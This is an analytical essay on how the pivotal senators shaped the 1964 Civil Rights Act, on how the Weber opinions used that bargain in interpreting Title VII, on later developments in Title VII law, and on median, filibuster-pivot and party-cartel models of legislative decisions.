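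Rodriguez and Weingast focus on the pivotal legislator because supporters changed the bill to win her vote, not because joining last makes her opinion count for more. The original bill could not pass and the changed one did, so the changes are part of the law. Rodriguez and Weingast call this focus partly "an accounting device" for finding those changes. If a senator trades her vote for a limit on fines, a court should give the limit its full effect but need not adopt her views on the rest of the bill.

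Elsewhere the article goes further and proposes judging court decisions from "the vantage point of the pivotal legislators". The two versions can give different answers when a case depends on a clause that those legislators never asked anyone to change. The first version is easier to defend because it only requires a court to take seriously what Congress altered.

The debate over schools only partly fits the theory of rhetoric. Jenkins and Peck (2025), in *The Collapse of the Civil Rights Coalition*, report that Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who opposed the bill, asked whether it would lead to the busing of pupils. Hubert Humphrey, the floor manager and a strong supporter, answered that the bill would end segregation but did not attempt to integrate schools. The Senate's version added a clause stating that the bill gave officials and courts no power to order busing for racial balance. Jacob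 Javits, another strong supporter, insisted that this clause only restated what the bill already meant.

Two ardent supporters put narrow readings on the record while northern colleagues were still worried about their own schools. McNollgast's earlier account, in which supporters make a bill sound modest to hesitant colleagues, explains this better. Humphrey's narrow answer is better evidence than a broad one would have been, because an ardent supporter would want courts to read the bill broadly.

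### Counting to 67

Southern Democrats tried to defeat the bill with a filibuster. Cloture, the vote to end debate, then required two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 voted. The Senate had rejected cloture in all eleven earlier votes on civil rights bills. Democrats held 67 seats, but 20 of those Democrats were southerners firmly opposed to the bill. That left at most 47 Democratic votes, so supporters needed at least 20 of the 33 Republicans. Rodriguez and Weingast count fewer than 20 liberal and moderate Republicans and conclude that conservative Republicans were pivotal.

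On June 10, 1964, the Senate voted for cloture by 71 to 29. According to the U.S. Senate's *Landmark Legislation*, 44 Democrats and 27 Republicans voted yes. Cloture required 67 votes, so 20 Republicans would have been enough if 47 Democrats had voted yes. With 44 Democrats in favor, it needed 23.

| Democrats for cloture | Number | Republicans needed to reach 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the twenty southerners | 47 | 20 |
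| Those Humphrey could rely on early in the debate | 41 | 26 |
| Those who voted for it on June 10 | 44 | 23 |

If the 44 Democrats all liked the bill more than any Republican did, the decisive senator was the 23rd most favourable Republican. The middle Republican was the 17th, so supporters then had to win over some of the more reluctant half of the party. That would still have been true if all 47 available Democrats had voted yes.

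The bill faced other veto gates besides cloture. The Senate's majority leader, Mike Mansfield, placed the House bill directly on the calendar to keep it out of the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, opposed civil rights laws. In the House, as Elinson describes in *Norm-Breakers, Rights-Makers* (2023), liberals had enlarged the Rules Committee to give it a sympathetic majority. They also leaked the names on a petition to force a civil rights bill out of committee, which exposed members who claimed to support civil rights but had not signed. McNollgast expect gatekeepers to win concessions because going around them takes effort. Supporters of the bill made that effort, and Eastland won no concessions through his formal power over it.

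### What the Senate changed

Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader in the Senate, had objected to parts of the House bill. As TIME's *The Congress* (1964) reported that June, he and his legal aides drew up some 70 amendments, many of them technical. After five meetings with Humphrey, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and others, he introduced a rewritten bill on May 26, usually called the Mansfield-Dirksen substitute. Its most important changes concerned employment:

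- The new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lost the power to sue employers and had to rely more on conciliation.
- Workers received a procedure for suing on their own behalf.
- The Attorney General could sue only over a pattern or practice of discrimination.
- State and local agencies got more authority to deal with complaints first.
- Section 703(j) stated that the title did not require employers to give preferential treatment because of a racial imbalance, a clause the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Steelworkers v. Weber*.

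The substitute put similar limits on federal lawsuits against hotels and restaurants, and it contained the clause on busing. The House bill had already stated that desegregation did not mean assigning pupils to schools to overcome racial imbalance, so Javits had some basis for calling the clause a restatement. But according to Jenkins and Peck, Dirksen had endorsed the bill partly because he was convinced it would not apply in the North. The new wording gave senators who shared his concern a firmer assurance than Humphrey's.

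The Senate adopted the substitute by 76 votes to 18 on June 17 and passed the bill by 73 to 27 two days later. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 2.

### Two accounts of Dirksen's part

Rodriguez and Weingast distinguish an "innocuous" Dirksen, whose amendments were mostly cosmetic, from an "indispensable" one, without whom the bill could not have passed. They complain that most standard histories are inconsistent about how supporters won over the pivotal Republicans. The Dirksen Congressional Center's *Everett Dirksen and the Civil Rights Act of 1964* gives both accounts on one page, describing the bill as "mostly rewritten" by Dirksen and his amendments as "minor tweaks".

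People at the time also disagreed, and often had reasons to slant their answers. TIME said that Dirksen "practically wrote the thing". On the day the bill passed, a speaker in the Senate compared him to Lincoln and said there would have been no civil rights bill without him (U.S. Senate, 1964). The bill's two leading House sponsors, Emanuel Celler and William McCulloch, announced that none of the Senate's amendments did "serious violence" to its purpose. They wanted the House to accept the amendments quickly, because a conference between the chambers could have led to another filibuster.

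Both accounts can be true, since a small change may be enough to win over a hesitant senator. But a court needs to know how large the change was. Taking away the commission's power to sue seems more than cosmetic, because it left many workers to bring their own cases. Jenkins and Peck mention research on how courts and political action outside Congress later turned weaknesses in the Act into strong policies. If so, supporters could have given up a good deal in 1964 through a concession that mattered less in later years.

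Dirksen may also have been indispensable because some conservatives followed their leader in voting for cloture, largely regardless of the bill's text. This possibility complicates Rodriguez and Weingast's argument, which depends on the changes that won the pivotal votes. If Dirksen's endorsement would have won the same votes with half as many amendments, the other half were not needed to win them. Those amendments would still be law, but only because Congress enacted them.

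### Who the pivot was

Cloture needed 67 votes and received 71, so defeating it would have required five of its supporters to vote no. The U.S. Senate's *Civil Rights Filibuster Ended* calls the 67th vote, cast by John Williams of Delaware, decisive, but his vote came 67th because the clerk called the names in alphabetical order. The same account mentions six wavering senators, who together could have defeated cloture.

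In the 1964 cloture vote, seven Republicans voted to end a civil rights filibuster for the first time: Bourke Hickenlooper and Jack Miller of Iowa, Carl Curtis and Roman Hruska of Nebraska, Frank Carlson of Kansas, Karl Mundt of South Dakota and Len Jordan of Idaho. All but Jordan, a relative newcomer, had long records of opposing such motions. Without the seven, cloture would have had 64 votes and failed. Four Democrats also voted to end a civil rights filibuster for the first time, but cloture would still have had exactly the 67 votes it needed without them. This supports Rodriguez and Weingast's claim that conservative Republicans were pivotal, provided that "the pivot" means a group. Miller belonged to that group, which gives a judge another reason to take seriously the question about ability tests that Nourse relies on.

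Some of these senators tried to use their position. Hickenlooper, who said that 17 to 20 Republicans supported him, asked for votes on three amendments before cloture but denied that he was offering a trade. Mundt told reporters more bluntly that the group had "the controlling votes for cloture". The leaders postponed the cloture vote by a day, and the Senate voted on the amendments on June 9.

| Sponsor | Proposal | Result |
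|---|---|---|
| Thruston Morton of Kentucky | A right to a jury in criminal contempt cases under the Act, except voting cases | Adopted, 51–48 |
| Hickenlooper | No federal money to train school staff to handle desegregation | Rejected, 40–56 |
| Norris Cotton of New Hampshire | Apply the employment title only to employers and unions with at least 100 workers, rather than 25 | Rejected, 34–63 |

Cotton's amendment would have left about 8 million workers outside Title VII. The bill's supporters rejected it, but Cotton, Hickenlooper and Morton still voted for cloture the next day. The pivotal Republicans had asked for more than they needed to vote for cloture. The earlier changes may have been enough for them, or they may not have wanted to be blamed for killing the bill.

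Nine days later Hickenlooper and Cotton voted against the bill itself, while two Republicans who had opposed cloture, Wallace Bennett of Utah and Milton Young of North Dakota, voted for it. Senators evidently judged cloture separately from civil rights. Barry Goldwater of Arizona said that he opposed cloture to protect small states. These votes don't fit on a single line from the bill's strongest supporter to its strongest opponent, so the "23rd most favourable Republican" is only an approximation.

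The two votes also make it harder for a judge to decide whose statements to trust. McNollgast would leave Hickenlooper out of the enacting coalition because he opposed the bill at the end, although he had voted for cloture, the hardest vote to win. The accounting version of Rodriguez and Weingast's claim fits his case better, because under it any change that won his vote for cloture counts, but his later speech against the bill does not.

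The same accounting excludes some well-known parts of the Act. After cloture, the Senate accepted the clause on ability tests that the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Griggs*. That clause can't have won anyone's vote to end the debate unless the bill's managers had promised it beforehand.

### What ideal points add

Rodriguez and Weingast's case also relies on estimates that place the median Republican senator to the right of every northern Democrat and nearly as far right as the median southern Democrat. But on the day before cloture, when Sam Ervin of North Carolina moved to delete the employment title, Republicans voted 20 to 12 to keep it. Southern Democrats, counting Oklahoma's two, voted 20 to 3 to delete it. The two groups were much closer on jury trials, which Republicans supported 20 to 13 and southern Democrats 22 to 1. General conservatism was a poor guide to what a Republican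 wanted from this bill. Still, the vote on Ervin's motion came after Dirksen had agreed on a weaker title, so it doesn't show how many Republicans would have voted to keep the House's version.

Jeong, Miller and Sened (2009), in *Closing the Deal*, estimated senators' ideal points for four major civil rights acts, allowing for more than one dimension. They found that the final laws were some distance from what the winning coalitions liked best. Opponents could offer amendments that appealed to pivotal members of the coalition, so supporters needed a bill that could survive them. That meant finding one in the uncovered set, which contains every bill that no other bill covers. One bill covers another if it would beat the other in a majority vote and would also beat everything the other could beat. For example, a bill with paperwork that everyone dislikes is covered by the same bill without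 the paperwork.

This is good evidence that supporters made real compromises, and it counts against the view that the amendments were purely cosmetic. It is weaker evidence about any particular clause, because the uncovered set can contain many different bills. The uncovered set is also usually defined for majority votes, while cloture required a two-thirds vote.

More generally, Lapinski (2016) and his co-authors, who studied conflicts over African American civil rights since 1877, warn that ideal points reveal little about past disagreements unless one accounts for how the content of policy changed. For example, northern senators who opposed cloture on a bill about literacy tests in 1962 and supported cloture on the Civil Rights Act in 1964 were voting on very different bills.

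Members of Congress may also have changed their minds. Brady, Ferejohn and Pope (2005), in *Congress and Civil Rights Policy*, report that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 won 43 more votes in the House than the 1964 Act had. Seats that changed party account for 13 of these, and new members from the same party as their predecessors account for at most 7. More than half of the increase therefore came from members who had stayed in the House, although Brady and colleagues consider the 1965 bill more liberal. They suspect that Martin Luther King Jr.'s campaign changed what members believed about the injustice of segregation, but admit that this is difficult to prove.

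For the Senate, they report only the median score on a scale of liberal voting, which rose from about 42 in 1960 to 49 in 1965. This score covers all issues and describes the middle senator rather than the 67th, so it does not directly test the cloture vote. But if some Republican senators changed their minds in the spring of 1964, as House members did over the following year, part of the coalition joined without any concession in the bill's text. Richard Russell of Georgia, who led the filibuster, blamed his defeat on pressure from President Johnson and the clergy.

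### Whether the votes could have been cheaper

Early in the bargaining, by TIME's account, supporters could count on 41 Democrats and 12 to 14 Republicans, which left them 12 to 14 votes short. They ended with 27 Republicans, four more than they needed. In principle they could have conceded a little less and done without the four Republicans who required the largest concessions, but the leaders did not know the count in advance. Humphrey and his Republican co-manager, Thomas Kuchel, concluded only the day before the vote that they had 67 votes. Withdrawing a concession might also have lost several other senators, because a concession in the text applies to everyone.

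Some Democrats could be won over with fewer changes to the bill's text. Carl Hayden of Arizona had told Mansfield that he might vote for cloture if his vote was needed, and he voted no once it wasn't. Labour unions reportedly pressed Howard Cannon of Nevada, who had never voted for cloture before. But only three Democrats from outside the South voted no, and one of them, Byrd, had just spoken against the bill for 14 hours. Winning the other two would have reduced the number of Republicans needed from 23 to 21, still well past the middle of their party.

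The House vote gives some reason to think that Republicans would have accepted fewer concessions than Dirksen won. In February, 138 of the 172 House Republicans who voted (80%) supported the bill without Dirksen's changes, and 82% of Senate Republicans later voted for cloture with them. However, House Republican leaders had already obtained a milder bill than Celler's subcommittee wanted, and voting for a bill is different from voting to end a filibuster against it.

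Fair housing is another possible comparison. A filibuster killed a ban on housing discrimination in 1966, and Jenkins and Peck argue that Congress passed one in 1968 only because it left white sellers some room to discriminate. This would suggest that pressure without concessions was not enough. But Brady and colleagues report that most accounts describe the 1968 measure as somewhat stronger than the earlier one, and that support in the House grew anyway.

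A judge can establish that the employment commission lost its power to sue during negotiations to win Republican votes. But the Senate never held a cloture vote on the House's version of the 1964 bill, so a judge cannot establish whether 23 Republicans would have voted for cloture if the commission had kept that power.

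## Steelworkers v. Weber and the bargain over racial preferences

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted Section 703(j), a clause in the Mansfield-Dirksen substitute, in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The case concerned Kaiser's aluminium plant in Gramercy, Louisiana. About 39% of the local workforce was Black, but only 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft workers (5 of 273) were. Kaiser had hired only people with craft experience for these jobs, and craft unions had long excluded Black workers. In 1974 Kaiser and the United Steelworkers agreed to train production workers for craft jobs at 15 plants. They reserved half of the training places for Black workers until the Black share of craft jobs matched the Black share of the local workforce.

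The places went to the longest-serving workers within each racial group. In the first year Gramercy took seven Black trainees and six white ones. Brian Weber, a white worker hired in 1968, was rejected from all three programmes he applied for, although two of the successful Black applicants had less seniority than he did. He sued on behalf of the plant's white workers and won in both lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two, with two justices taking no part.

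The case depended on three clauses of Title VII:

- *Section 703(a)* makes it unlawful for an employer "to discriminate against any individual" in hiring, pay or working conditions "because of such individual's race".
- *Section 703(d)* applies the same ban to training, "including on-the-job training programs".
- *Section 703(j)* states that nothing in the title "shall be interpreted to require any employer" to "grant preferential treatment" to a group because of a racial imbalance in the workforce.

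### "Require" but not "permit"

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, granted that Weber's argument from the first two clauses was "not without force". But he thought that a literal reading would defeat the purpose of the Act, which was to open jobs to Black workers. Turning to section 703(j), he said opponents of the bill had complained that it would require employers to prefer minority workers, and that employers would do so even if the law did not require it. Congress could have answered both complaints by writing that Title VII would not "require or permit" preferences. It wrote only "require", so Brennan inferred that employers could still adopt preferences voluntarily.

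His explanation of that choice is close to positive political theory. He wrote that Title VII could not have passed without legislators who traditionally resisted federal regulation of business. They demanded "as a price for their support" that the law disturb managers and unions as little as possible, and Dirksen proposed section 703(j) to protect this compromise. A ban on voluntary preferences would have given the federal government more control over employers, which these members did not want.

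Brennan kept the ruling narrow. Kaiser's plan dismissed no white workers, left half the places open to them, and would end once the imbalance was gone. The last point was doubtful, because a manager at the plant had testified that Kaiser would keep filling 39% of the places with minority workers after it reached its goal.

Justice Harry Blackmun joined the opinion with misgivings. He conceded that the 1964 Congress "probably thought it was adopting a principle of nondiscrimination" that protected both races. He sided with Kaiser mainly for practical reasons. Read literally, Title VII left an employer liable to Black workers for past discrimination and to white workers for any attempt to make up for it. He would have preferred a rule that let employers respond to an "arguable violation" of the Act, but he accepted the broader one, noting that Congress could change it. Chief Justice Warren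 Burger wrote in dissent that he would be inclined to vote for what the Court had allowed if he were a member of Congress, but he thought the text plainly forbade it.

### Rehnquist's reply

Justice William Rehnquist began his dissent with the statute's text. He argued that Congress had no reason to mention voluntary preferences in section 703(j), which covers how courts and agencies interpret the title, because sections 703(a) and (d) already banned employers from using them. He added that Congress permitted a preference explicitly when it wanted one, as in section 703(i), which lets businesses near Indian reservations favour Indians who live there.

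Rehnquist then reviewed the debates at length. Opponents had complained that federal agencies would treat any racial imbalance as discrimination and force employers to use quotas. He found that in 83 days of Senate debate nobody had suggested that the bill would let employers prefer minority workers voluntarily. Brennan had taken the second complaint from a speech by John Sparkman of Alabama. Rehnquist quoted more of the speech, in which Sparkman described federal agents telling an employer whom to hire.

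Rehnquist did the same with two passages that Brennan had quoted from the House Judiciary Committee's report. In the first, the committee hoped for "voluntary or local resolution of other forms of discrimination". The next sentences list employment among the areas where the bill would prohibit discrimination, so the "other forms" were probably outside those areas. The second passage, about leaving management undisturbed, came from Republicans on the committee who supported the bill. They made an exception for correcting discrimination, and wanted jobs "strictly filled on the basis of qualification". Both corrections seem right. The second weakens Brennan's argument more, because the passage was his main evidence of what reluctant supporters had demanded. The passage also dates from 1963, months before the Senate wrote section 703(j).

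*The Exorbitant Cost of Redistributing Injustice* (Walker 1979), an article critical of the ruling, gives a possible reason why nobody discussed voluntary quotas. President Kennedy had introduced the term "affirmative action" in a 1961 order to federal contractors. Under the voluntary programme that followed, companies promised to recruit and train minority workers and not to discriminate, but they did not promise to hire by numbers. More than 200 large companies had joined by August 1964. A legislator who praised voluntary efforts that year probably had something like this in mind. If so, many members may never have thought about a plan like Kaiser's.

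### Who spoke, and when

The table sorts the main statements cited in the two opinions by whether they were made before or after May 26, 1964, when Dirksen introduced the substitute.

| Speaker | Position on the bill | What they said | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the substitute** | | | |
| Emanuel Celler, House sponsor | Ardent supporter | Employers may not discriminate against workers or in their favour because of race | Rehnquist |
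| Hubert Humphrey, March 30 | Ardent supporter and floor manager | Black workers need access to better jobs; race must not be a basis for hiring | Brennan for the first point, Rehnquist for the second |
| Joseph Clark and Clifford Case | Ardent supporters in charge of Title VII | An employer with an all-white workforce may not prefer Black applicants for future vacancies | Rehnquist |
| Frank Carlson | Pivot | The bill does not authorise quotas | Both |
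| Sparkman | Opponent | Federal agencies will push employers into quotas | Both |
| Humphrey, May 25 | Ardent supporter and floor manager | Title VII would prohibit preferential treatment for any group | Rehnquist |
| **After the substitute** | | | |
| Everett Dirksen | Leader of the pivotal party | Employers will not have to adopt quotas | Brennan |
| Leverett Saltonstall | Senior Republican, explaining the substitute | It "specifically prohibits" preferential treatment | Rehnquist |
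| Humphrey | Ardent supporter and floor manager | Section 703(j) does not change the substance of the title | Rehnquist |
| Norris Cotton and Carl Curtis, June 9 | Pivots | Title VII would stop an employer from favouring minority workers to help them | Rehnquist |
| Jack Miller, after cloture | Pivot | Federal employees should not interfere with businesses over racial balance | Brennan |
| Clark MacGregor, House, July 2 | Republican who helped draft the bill | Communities and individuals should settle questions about quotas | Brennan |

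Brennan and Rehnquist quoted from adjacent pages of the same Humphrey speech in the Congressional Record. Brennan used what Humphrey said about the Act's purpose, and Rehnquist used what Humphrey said about how the Act would achieve it. The passage Rehnquist used is better evidence of whether a particular method was lawful.

Under McNollgast's canons, the assurances from Humphrey, Clark and Case are among the most reliable statements in the record, because these senators were managing the bill and answering fears that could have lost them votes. Most of the assurances concerned compulsory quotas. Humphrey offered to eat the pages of the bill if an opponent could find a clause that made employers hire by percentage. But the Clark-Case memorandum and Humphrey's speech of May 25 ruled out preferences altogether.

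Brennan discounted these statements because they came before section 703(j). Nourse quotes Rodriguez and Weingast's similar view that the memorandum "cannot be considered a definitive illumination" of the framers' intent, because Clark and Case wrote it before the substitute. This objection would be strong if the substitute had rewritten the ban on discrimination, but it left the ban unchanged. Humphrey also told the Senate that section 703(j) only stated what supporters had said all along. The earlier explanations of the ban are therefore still evidence of what it means.

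Brennan also claimed that nobody suggested voluntary preferences would be unlawful after section 703(j) was adopted. But two of the remarks he cited as coming after its adoption, by Dirksen and Clark, came before the Senate adopted the substitute on June 17. If he was counting from the day Dirksen introduced the substitute, he also had to count Saltonstall's speech and the exchange between Cotton and Curtis, which contradict his claim.

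He also argued that Kaiser was trying to create a racial balance, whereas Clark and Case had written that a deliberate attempt to "maintain a racial balance" would violate the title. Rehnquist replied that either aim requires an employer to choose workers by race. The memorandum's example of an all-white workforce supports him, since such an employer has no balance to maintain. Blackmun suggested that the Court had earlier confined that passage to the protection of seniority systems, but its words about future vacancies are not limited to seniority.

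### Why both sides can claim the pivots

On June 9 Cotton and Curtis discussed an employer who wanted to hire minority workers to give them more opportunity. Curtis asked whether this would count as discrimination under Title VII. Cotton said it certainly would, if someone complained of losing a job because of it. Curtis thought such employers deserved praise instead of a ban, and Cotton agreed. Rehnquist called this the only exchange on the Senate floor that raised the possibility of a plan like Kaiser's.

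He described both men as opponents of Title VII, and Nourse criticises him for relying on opponents. But both were among the conservative Republicans who voted for cloture the next day. They disliked the title, but the bill's managers needed votes like theirs.

The two senators' understanding of the bill supports Weber, although what they wanted it to do supports Kaiser. But Cotton had a reason to make the title sound intrusive, since he was proposing to exempt employers with fewer than 100 workers. Rehnquist pointed out that Dirksen and Humphrey spoke immediately afterwards and didn't correct him. Their failure to do so is weak evidence, because they had risen to defend the existing limit of 25 workers.

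Carlson's remarks appear in both opinions for a similar reason. The pivotal Republicans disliked federal control of business, and many of them also disliked hiring by race. Both views gave them reason to oppose compulsory quotas, so a speech against compulsory quotas doesn't show which view mattered more to the speaker. The two views conflict over voluntary quotas, because banning them is itself a form of federal control.

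The result therefore depends on which version of Rodriguez and Weingast's argument a court uses. If the court looks only for the changes that won the pivotal votes, it must give full effect to section 703(j) and never read Title VII as requiring preferences. That leaves the ban in sections 703(a) and (d) untouched, so Weber has the better case. If the court adopts the pivotal senators' point of view, it has to guess what they would have thought of Kaiser's plan, and the evidence is divided.

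In a later article, Rodriguez and Weingast argued that courts in the 1960s and 1970s read progressive laws so broadly that they undermined the deals made with moderates. In *The Problematic Nature of Contractionist Statutory Interpretations*, Slocum (2008) concludes from their work that such rulings can affect how legislators vote. After *Weber*, a moderate who opposed all preferences would have had good reason to insist on the words "require or permit". But *Weber* only partly fits Rodriguez and Weingast's argument, because it also left employers with more freedom, which some moderates wanted.

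Kaiser's choice was not entirely free, though. The Labor Department's contract compliance office had criticised the company's record, and the trial court found that Kaiser had acted mainly to keep its government contracts. Sparkman had predicted in 1964 that officials would use contracts this way. Miller's complaint about federal employees with ideas about racial balance also fits what happened. These facts weaken Brennan's claim to be protecting business from the government. But the pressure came from a presidential order to contractors, and section 703(j) limits only what Title VII requires. Striking down the plan would also have penalised Kaiser without directly restraining the agency.

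Nourse tends to disagree with the result in *Weber*, but she thinks scholars have underrated Brennan's opinion and overrated Rehnquist's. The law professor Philip Frickey, for example, called Brennan's opinion "a failure". She objects that Rehnquist spent pages on the early House bill, a minority report and the House debate, all of which came before section 703(j) existed. He also cited the Senate's debate on a failed motion to send the bill to committee. She thinks he should have concentrated on section 703(j) and the statements made after it.

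She adds that Brennan could have relied more on section 703(j) by arguing that it takes precedence over sections 703(a) and (d), since it is more specific and was part of the final compromise. This seems doubtful, because an employer who gives no preferences complies with all three clauses, so they don't conflict. Her shorter record would still include Saltonstall and Humphrey on Rehnquist's side. The text and the managers' explanations favour Weber, and Blackmun's practical argument is a better defence of the result than Brennan's account of the bargain.

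### Griggs and the seniority cases

Weber could sue because conservative Republicans had won a provision allowing private lawsuits in 1964. Civil rights advocates had not wanted such suits, according to *The Political Development of Job Discrimination Litigation, 1963–1976* (Farhang, 2009). Black workers used the same provision against Duke Power in *Griggs* (1971), the case on ability tests.

The Court held unanimously in *Griggs* that an employer can violate Title VII without meaning to discriminate. If a test or a diploma requirement excludes Black applicants at a higher rate, the employer must show that it is related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The ruling gave employers a new reason to watch the racial balance of their workforces, and Blackmun noted that a programme like Kaiser's made a disparate impact claim harder to prove.

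Selmi (2012) describes disparate impact as a theory that the Court created "in common law fashion", which suggests that it came more from judges than from the 1964 bargain. Section 706(g), which Rodriguez and Weingast call a missing piece of the puzzle, lets a court order a remedy when an employer has "intentionally" engaged in an unlawful practice. *Griggs* went beyond the statute if that word requires a purpose to discriminate, but is consistent with the statute if the employer need only have adopted the practice deliberately.

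The seniority cases are easier to reconcile with the bargain. Section 703(h) of the substitute protected genuine seniority systems, and the bill's managers had promised that established seniority rights would survive. The Court gave this concession full effect in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), holding that such a system remains lawful even if it carries forward the effects of discrimination from before the Act.

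A year earlier, in *Franks v. Bowman*, the Court had allowed judges to award seniority to people whom an employer had illegally refused to hire. This did not break the managers' promise. When Clark and Case ruled out "special seniority rights" for Black workers, they were discussing employers who had discriminated before the title took effect, and *Franks* concerned people who had suffered discrimination afterwards.

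Rodriguez and Weingast accuse the Court of a "selective use of history" in these two cases. Its treatment of the Clark-Case memorandum gives them some support. The Court refused to give the memorandum controlling weight in *Griggs* and relied on it in *Teamsters*. Brennan then explained it away in *Weber*.

### The law in December 2026

*Weber* is still binding, but later decisions on Title VII have relied much more on precedent, text and the Constitution than on the bargain of 1964. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court extended *Weber* to a public employer that had considered sex in a promotion. Brennan, again writing for the majority, took Congress's failure to amend the Act after *Weber* as a sign that it accepted the ruling. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that Congress may fail to act because it can't agree on a change or doesn't care. McNollgast's warning about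 veto gates supports him. Justice Stevens, who had taken no part in *Weber*, thought it contradicted what the legislators who passed the Act had intended, but followed it for the sake of stability.

Disparate impact has had its own enacting coalition since 1991. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court had shifted the burden of proof on business necessity to workers. By then, as Selmi recounts, a majority of the justices seemed ready to abandon the theory. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote it into Title VII and put the burden back on employers. On the *Wards Cove* questions, the Act limits the legislative history that courts may use to one memorandum in the Congressional Record. The Act did not settle the dispute over *Weber*, because it provides only that its amendments do not affect affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law".

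The 2023 ruling against racial preferences in university admissions rested on the Constitution and on Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes. Brennan had argued in *Weber* that Titles VI and VII should not be read together, partly because Title VI has no clause like section 703(j). Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed in his concurrence to the 2023 ruling that the two titles ban discrimination in nearly the same words. If a majority applied that view to employment, *Weber* would be hard to defend.

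In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held unanimously that a heterosexual woman did not have to meet a higher standard of proof than a member of a minority group. Its main reason was that Title VII protects "any individual". The justices' reading of those words is closer to Rehnquist's than to Brennan's, though they did not decide whether voluntary affirmative action plans are lawful.

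The Trump administration went further on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office objected to holding employers liable for effects without regard to their likely intent. The office would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job and require workers to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. It called the commission's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate", which is close to what opponents feared in 1964. But its reported argument is about the Constitution rather than what Dirksen's party obtained. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

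Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that on June 30 the commission withdrew several decades-old guidance documents on voluntary affirmative action, having concluded that they were out of step with Title VII. An employer can still cite *Weber* in court, since the agency that enforces Title VII can't overrule the Supreme Court. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its disparate-impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

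Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* reports that the justices agreed on October 19 to hear a disparate-impact case about what evidence someone needs to show that a school admissions policy that doesn't mention race is racially discriminatory. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could affect employment law. The extent of that effect will depend on the decision's grounds. A constitutional ruling against liability for unequal effects could also limit the 1991 Act, but a narrower ruling about evidence in admissions cases would leave the Act's text in force.

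## Which legislators are decisive: the median, the filibuster and veto pivots, or the majority party

In 1964 the supporters of the civil rights bill needed 67 votes for cloture, and a reader can tell from the record whose votes they had to win. Most laws have no such vote on record, so a judge who wants to work out whose consent was required needs a theory of how Congress decides. Political scientists have argued mainly over three theories, which hold that the decisive legislators are the median member, the members who can sustain a filibuster or a veto, or the majority party.

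### One bill, three predictions

Suppose 100 senators have ideal points at 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 from left to right, which puts the median at about 50. The president's ideal point is 80, and the status quo is 75. Everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal point, and the House plays no part.

If the median legislator decides, as in the median voter theorem, policy moves from 75 to 50. But in a real Senate, the president, who much prefers 75 to 50, would veto the bill. Only the 62 senators to the left of 62.5 prefer 50 to 75, and an override takes 67 votes.

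Keith Krehbiel built his theory around this problem. Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), argues that the vote that matters is the one that overrides a veto or ends a filibuster, and that the vote completing a simple majority usually isn't enough. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, sets out the order of play:

1. The median legislator proposes a bill or accepts the status quo.
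2. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the three-fifths needed for cloture, decides whether the bill can go forward.
3. The president signs or vetoes it.
4. Congress can override a veto by two-thirds.

The median senator knows that the president will veto any move to the left of 75, so she needs the 67 senators at the left end of the line to override the veto. The hardest of these to win is the senator at 67, who is 8 points from the status quo and will accept a bill up to 8 points away on her other side, at 59. The median therefore proposes 59. The bill can also get cloture, because the 60th senator would have accepted anything down to 45.

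Some policies can't move at all. If the status quo were 65, the senator at 67 would reject any move to the left, so a veto would stand. The president would sign a move to the right, but cloture would need the 60 senators from 41 to 100, and the senator at 41 would refuse to move a policy further right if it was already to her right. Every policy between 41 and 67 is therefore stuck in what is called the gridlock interval, which also gives an agency room to shift a policy without Congress being able to respond.

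Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, concludes that gridlock occurs whether one party controls the government or two share control. In the example, even a president at 50, who fully agrees with the median, would shrink the gridlock interval only to the range from 41 to 60, because 41 senators on either side could still filibuster.

Magazinnik uses family leave as one example of a veto causing gridlock. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Congress failed to override him. The gridlock ended with the change of president, when Bill Clinton signed a family leave bill in February 1993, soon after taking office.

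McCubbins and the political scientist Gary Cox focus instead on the majority party. In their party cartel model, its leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Suppose the party sits mostly on the right of the Senate and its median member is at 70. If the leaders let a bill on this subject reach the floor, the chamber will amend it to 50, which is 20 points from the party's median. The status quo, at 75, is only 5 points away, so the leaders keep the bill off the floor and policy doesn't change.

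### When the existing policy is farther away

Now suppose the status quo is at 90 and everyone's position is unchanged. The senator at 67 is 23 points from the status quo and would accept a bill as far left as 44. The median doesn't want to go that far, so she proposes 50. The president vetoes it, but 69 senators prefer it to 90, which is enough to override him. The senator at 67, who held the bill at 59 in the first case, has no effect on its content here.

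The cartel model's prediction changes at almost exactly this point. *Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton 2007) gives the general rule that a gatekeeper blocks bills to change any status quo between the chamber median's ideal point and the point equally far from the gatekeeper on the other side. Here that range runs from 50 to 90. At 90 the gatekeeper, who is the party's median member, is indifferent, and at 91 she would let the bill through.

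| Status quo | If the median rules | Pivotal politics | Party cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 38 | 50 | 44, the most the senator at 41 will accept | 50 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 (gridlock) | 60 (blocked) |
| 75 | 50 | 59, the least the senator at 67 will accept | 75 (blocked) |
| 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 or 90 (party indifferent) |
| 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

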